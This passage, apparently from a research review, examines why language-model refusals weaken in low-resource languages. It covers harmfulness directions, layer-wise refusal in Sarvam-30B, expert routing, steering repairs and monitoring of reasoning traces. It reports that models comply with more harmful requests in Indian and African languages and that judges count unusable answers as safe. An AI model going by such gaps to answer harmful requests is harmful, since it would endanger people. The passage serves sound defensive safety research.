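Each measure therefore supports a narrower claim than its users sometimes make:

| Measure | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Directions point the same way | One may be much shorter |
| Retained share | Harm raises the score along the English direction | The whole language may score too low |
| AUC | Harmful requests usually score higher | Scores may not reach the refusal threshold |
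| Silhouette | Clusters are compact and distinct | Both may be on the same side of the threshold |

On the evidence so far, models usually retain enough signal in low-resource languages to distinguish obviously harmful requests from ordinary ones. It is much less clear whether they can distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one in similar words. Safeguards need the second distinction to protect people without refusing harmless requests such as the question about painkillers.

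### When the model misunderstands the request

A model can't be expected to recognise harm in a request it doesn't understand. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked models to summarise in English the goal of harmful requests. Four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in four lower-resource languages. A low harmfulness score for such a request may accurately reflect how little the model understood.

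The same study examined 200 answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful, from tests involving web pages in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40% were genuine refusals, and just over half avoided the required language or were otherwise unusable. A model can therefore look safe because it fails to produce a usable answer, and this apparent safety may disappear as the model gets better at the language.

Failure to understand explains only part of the problem. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) found that open models could often identify what a request meant without using that understanding when they responded. Having the models restate the request first raised refusal in 11 of 15 tests.

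### From recognition to refusal in Sarvam-30B

Sarvam-30B is an open reasoning model built for English and the main languages of India. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) traces how the model gets from a harmful request to a refusal in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The study used 100 harmful requests, each with a matched harmless one, in all six languages.

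The model's middle layers seem to be largely shared across languages. A classifier identified a request's language from the model's internal states 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11, and 96% at layer 18, the last layer. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. At layer 11, the harmfulness direction for English had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with those for the Indian languages, which averaged 0.95 with each other.

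The signal was weaker outside English. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. Multiplying the length ratio by the cosine (0.90) gives a retained share of about 53% to 60%, far more than Oppong and colleagues found in African languages. A harm classifier was also about seven percentage points more accurate in English.

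Kompella and Mahajan then compared the model's states when it refused with its states when it complied. The difference, which they treat as the change that produces refusal, was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 when averaged across languages. Its length grew steadily, from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Most of the change associated with refusal therefore comes after the middle layers, where the model recognises harm.

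The two directions could still be connected despite being perpendicular, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the researchers measured these two at different points in the text. Their better evidence comes from adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10. When they added it in a single pass, words of refusal became more likely for a few layers, but the effect was gone by the last layer. When they added it at every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, along with 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size restored refusal for about 13% of the harmful requests.

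So the signal for harm does lead to refusal, but apparently through many steps of writing. Adding the direction worked well from layer 5 to layer 10 and much less well after layer 11 or 12. By then, the earlier layers seem to have largely determined whether the model will refuse.

The later layers are also where the languages diverge. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only six of them. For each language and layer, Kompella and Mahajan found the ten experts whose use was most closely related to whether a request was harmful. They then compared pairs of languages by dividing the number of experts in both languages' sets by the number in either set.

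At layer 11, the experts identified for English and for the Indian languages had an average overlap of 0.43, the same as two sets of ten with six in common (6/14). By layer 18, the overlap had fallen to 0.03, which is no more than chance. English safety training could therefore strengthen experts in later layers that the model hardly uses for harmful requests in Bengali. That would explain the refusal gap, but the researchers identified the experts by correlation and didn't test whether changing them in one language leaves other languages unaffected.

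The researchers tested ways to strengthen refusal in the last layer. Halving the output of its attention, the part that draws on earlier tokens, restored refusal in 54% of the harmful cases and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Amplifying the experts that push towards refusal damaged the model's writing much more. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a second mixture-of-experts model, had a similar fall in expert overlap. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. But refusal was harder to strengthen in this second model, and the researchers didn't repeat the tests of refusal during writing with it.

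Sarvam-30B reasons mostly in Latin script, even when the request is in an Indian language. Between 90% and 95% of the characters in its traces were basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Some of this text could be an Indian language written in Latin letters, but the logit lens also showed English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" by layer 9. The lens favours English, so this is only weak evidence that the layers process requests in English. Still, reasoning in Latin script didn't prevent the model from answering harmful requests in Indian languages.

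A monitor validated on English might be able to detect how such a model decides whether to refuse. If the decision develops as the model writes, some of it may take place in the reasoning trace. But adding a direction at every token changes the model's internal states as well as its text, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decision a monitor could detect from the text.

### What the bilingual models got right

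The experiments provide some support for three of the four arrangements drawn from the psycholinguistic models. The directions are nearly parallel in languages where models refuse reliably, which fits a shared store of concepts. Lower scores in low-resource languages fit the weak links of the Revised Hierarchical Model. Sarvam-30B fits this model particularly well, because its directions for the Indian languages point almost the same way as the English one but are only about 60% to 65% as long.

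If the links are weak, the gap between harmful and harmless scores should shrink. Aziz and colleagues' lower scores could also come from a shift that affects every request in a language, like the language shift in Mathewson's sum for translated words. A new threshold fully corrects such a shift. But if the gap shrinks, harmful and harmless scores may overlap, and then no threshold can completely separate them. In the two-dimensional example, the scores shift and the gap also shrinks, since the harmless average falls by 1.6 between English and Bengali and the harmful average falls by 3.6.

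Sarvam-30B's diverging experts resemble the arrangement derived from BIA+, in which a language-specific stage follows a shared process of recognition. However, BIA+ predicts only that the response may not match what was recognised. It does not predict that this will happen more in Bengali than in English, which depends on how developers trained the model to refuse.

The explanation that models keep separate stores for each language has the least support. The Bashkir direction looked separate at one layer but shared at another, and the English direction still reduced harmful compliance by more than half. Oppong and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence for separation. However, the Swahili direction was partly aligned with the English one in Llama and slightly opposed to it in Mistral and Qwen, so any separation depends on the model as well as the language.

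These arrangements can occur together. In Sarvam-30B, a Bengali request produces a weaker harm signal than an English one, and the signal then passes through different experts in the late layers. If a developer corrected only the threshold, the model might still not refuse.

Developers should therefore test the model in the language concerned before choosing a repair. If it can't summarise Bengali requests correctly, it needs more training in Bengali before anyone can interpret its harmfulness scores. If it understands the requests but its scores don't separate harmful ones from similar harmless ones, it needs training on matched examples of both, like those used in the multilingual safety training described earlier. If the scores separate the two well but are too low, a few dozen examples may be enough to recalibrate them.

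*HARC* (2026) proposes further training for models that have a high score for harm but still answer. The training ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, in both the prompt and the reply. The method isn't specifically multilingual, so a developer would have to check whether a link trained in English also holds for requests in Bengali.
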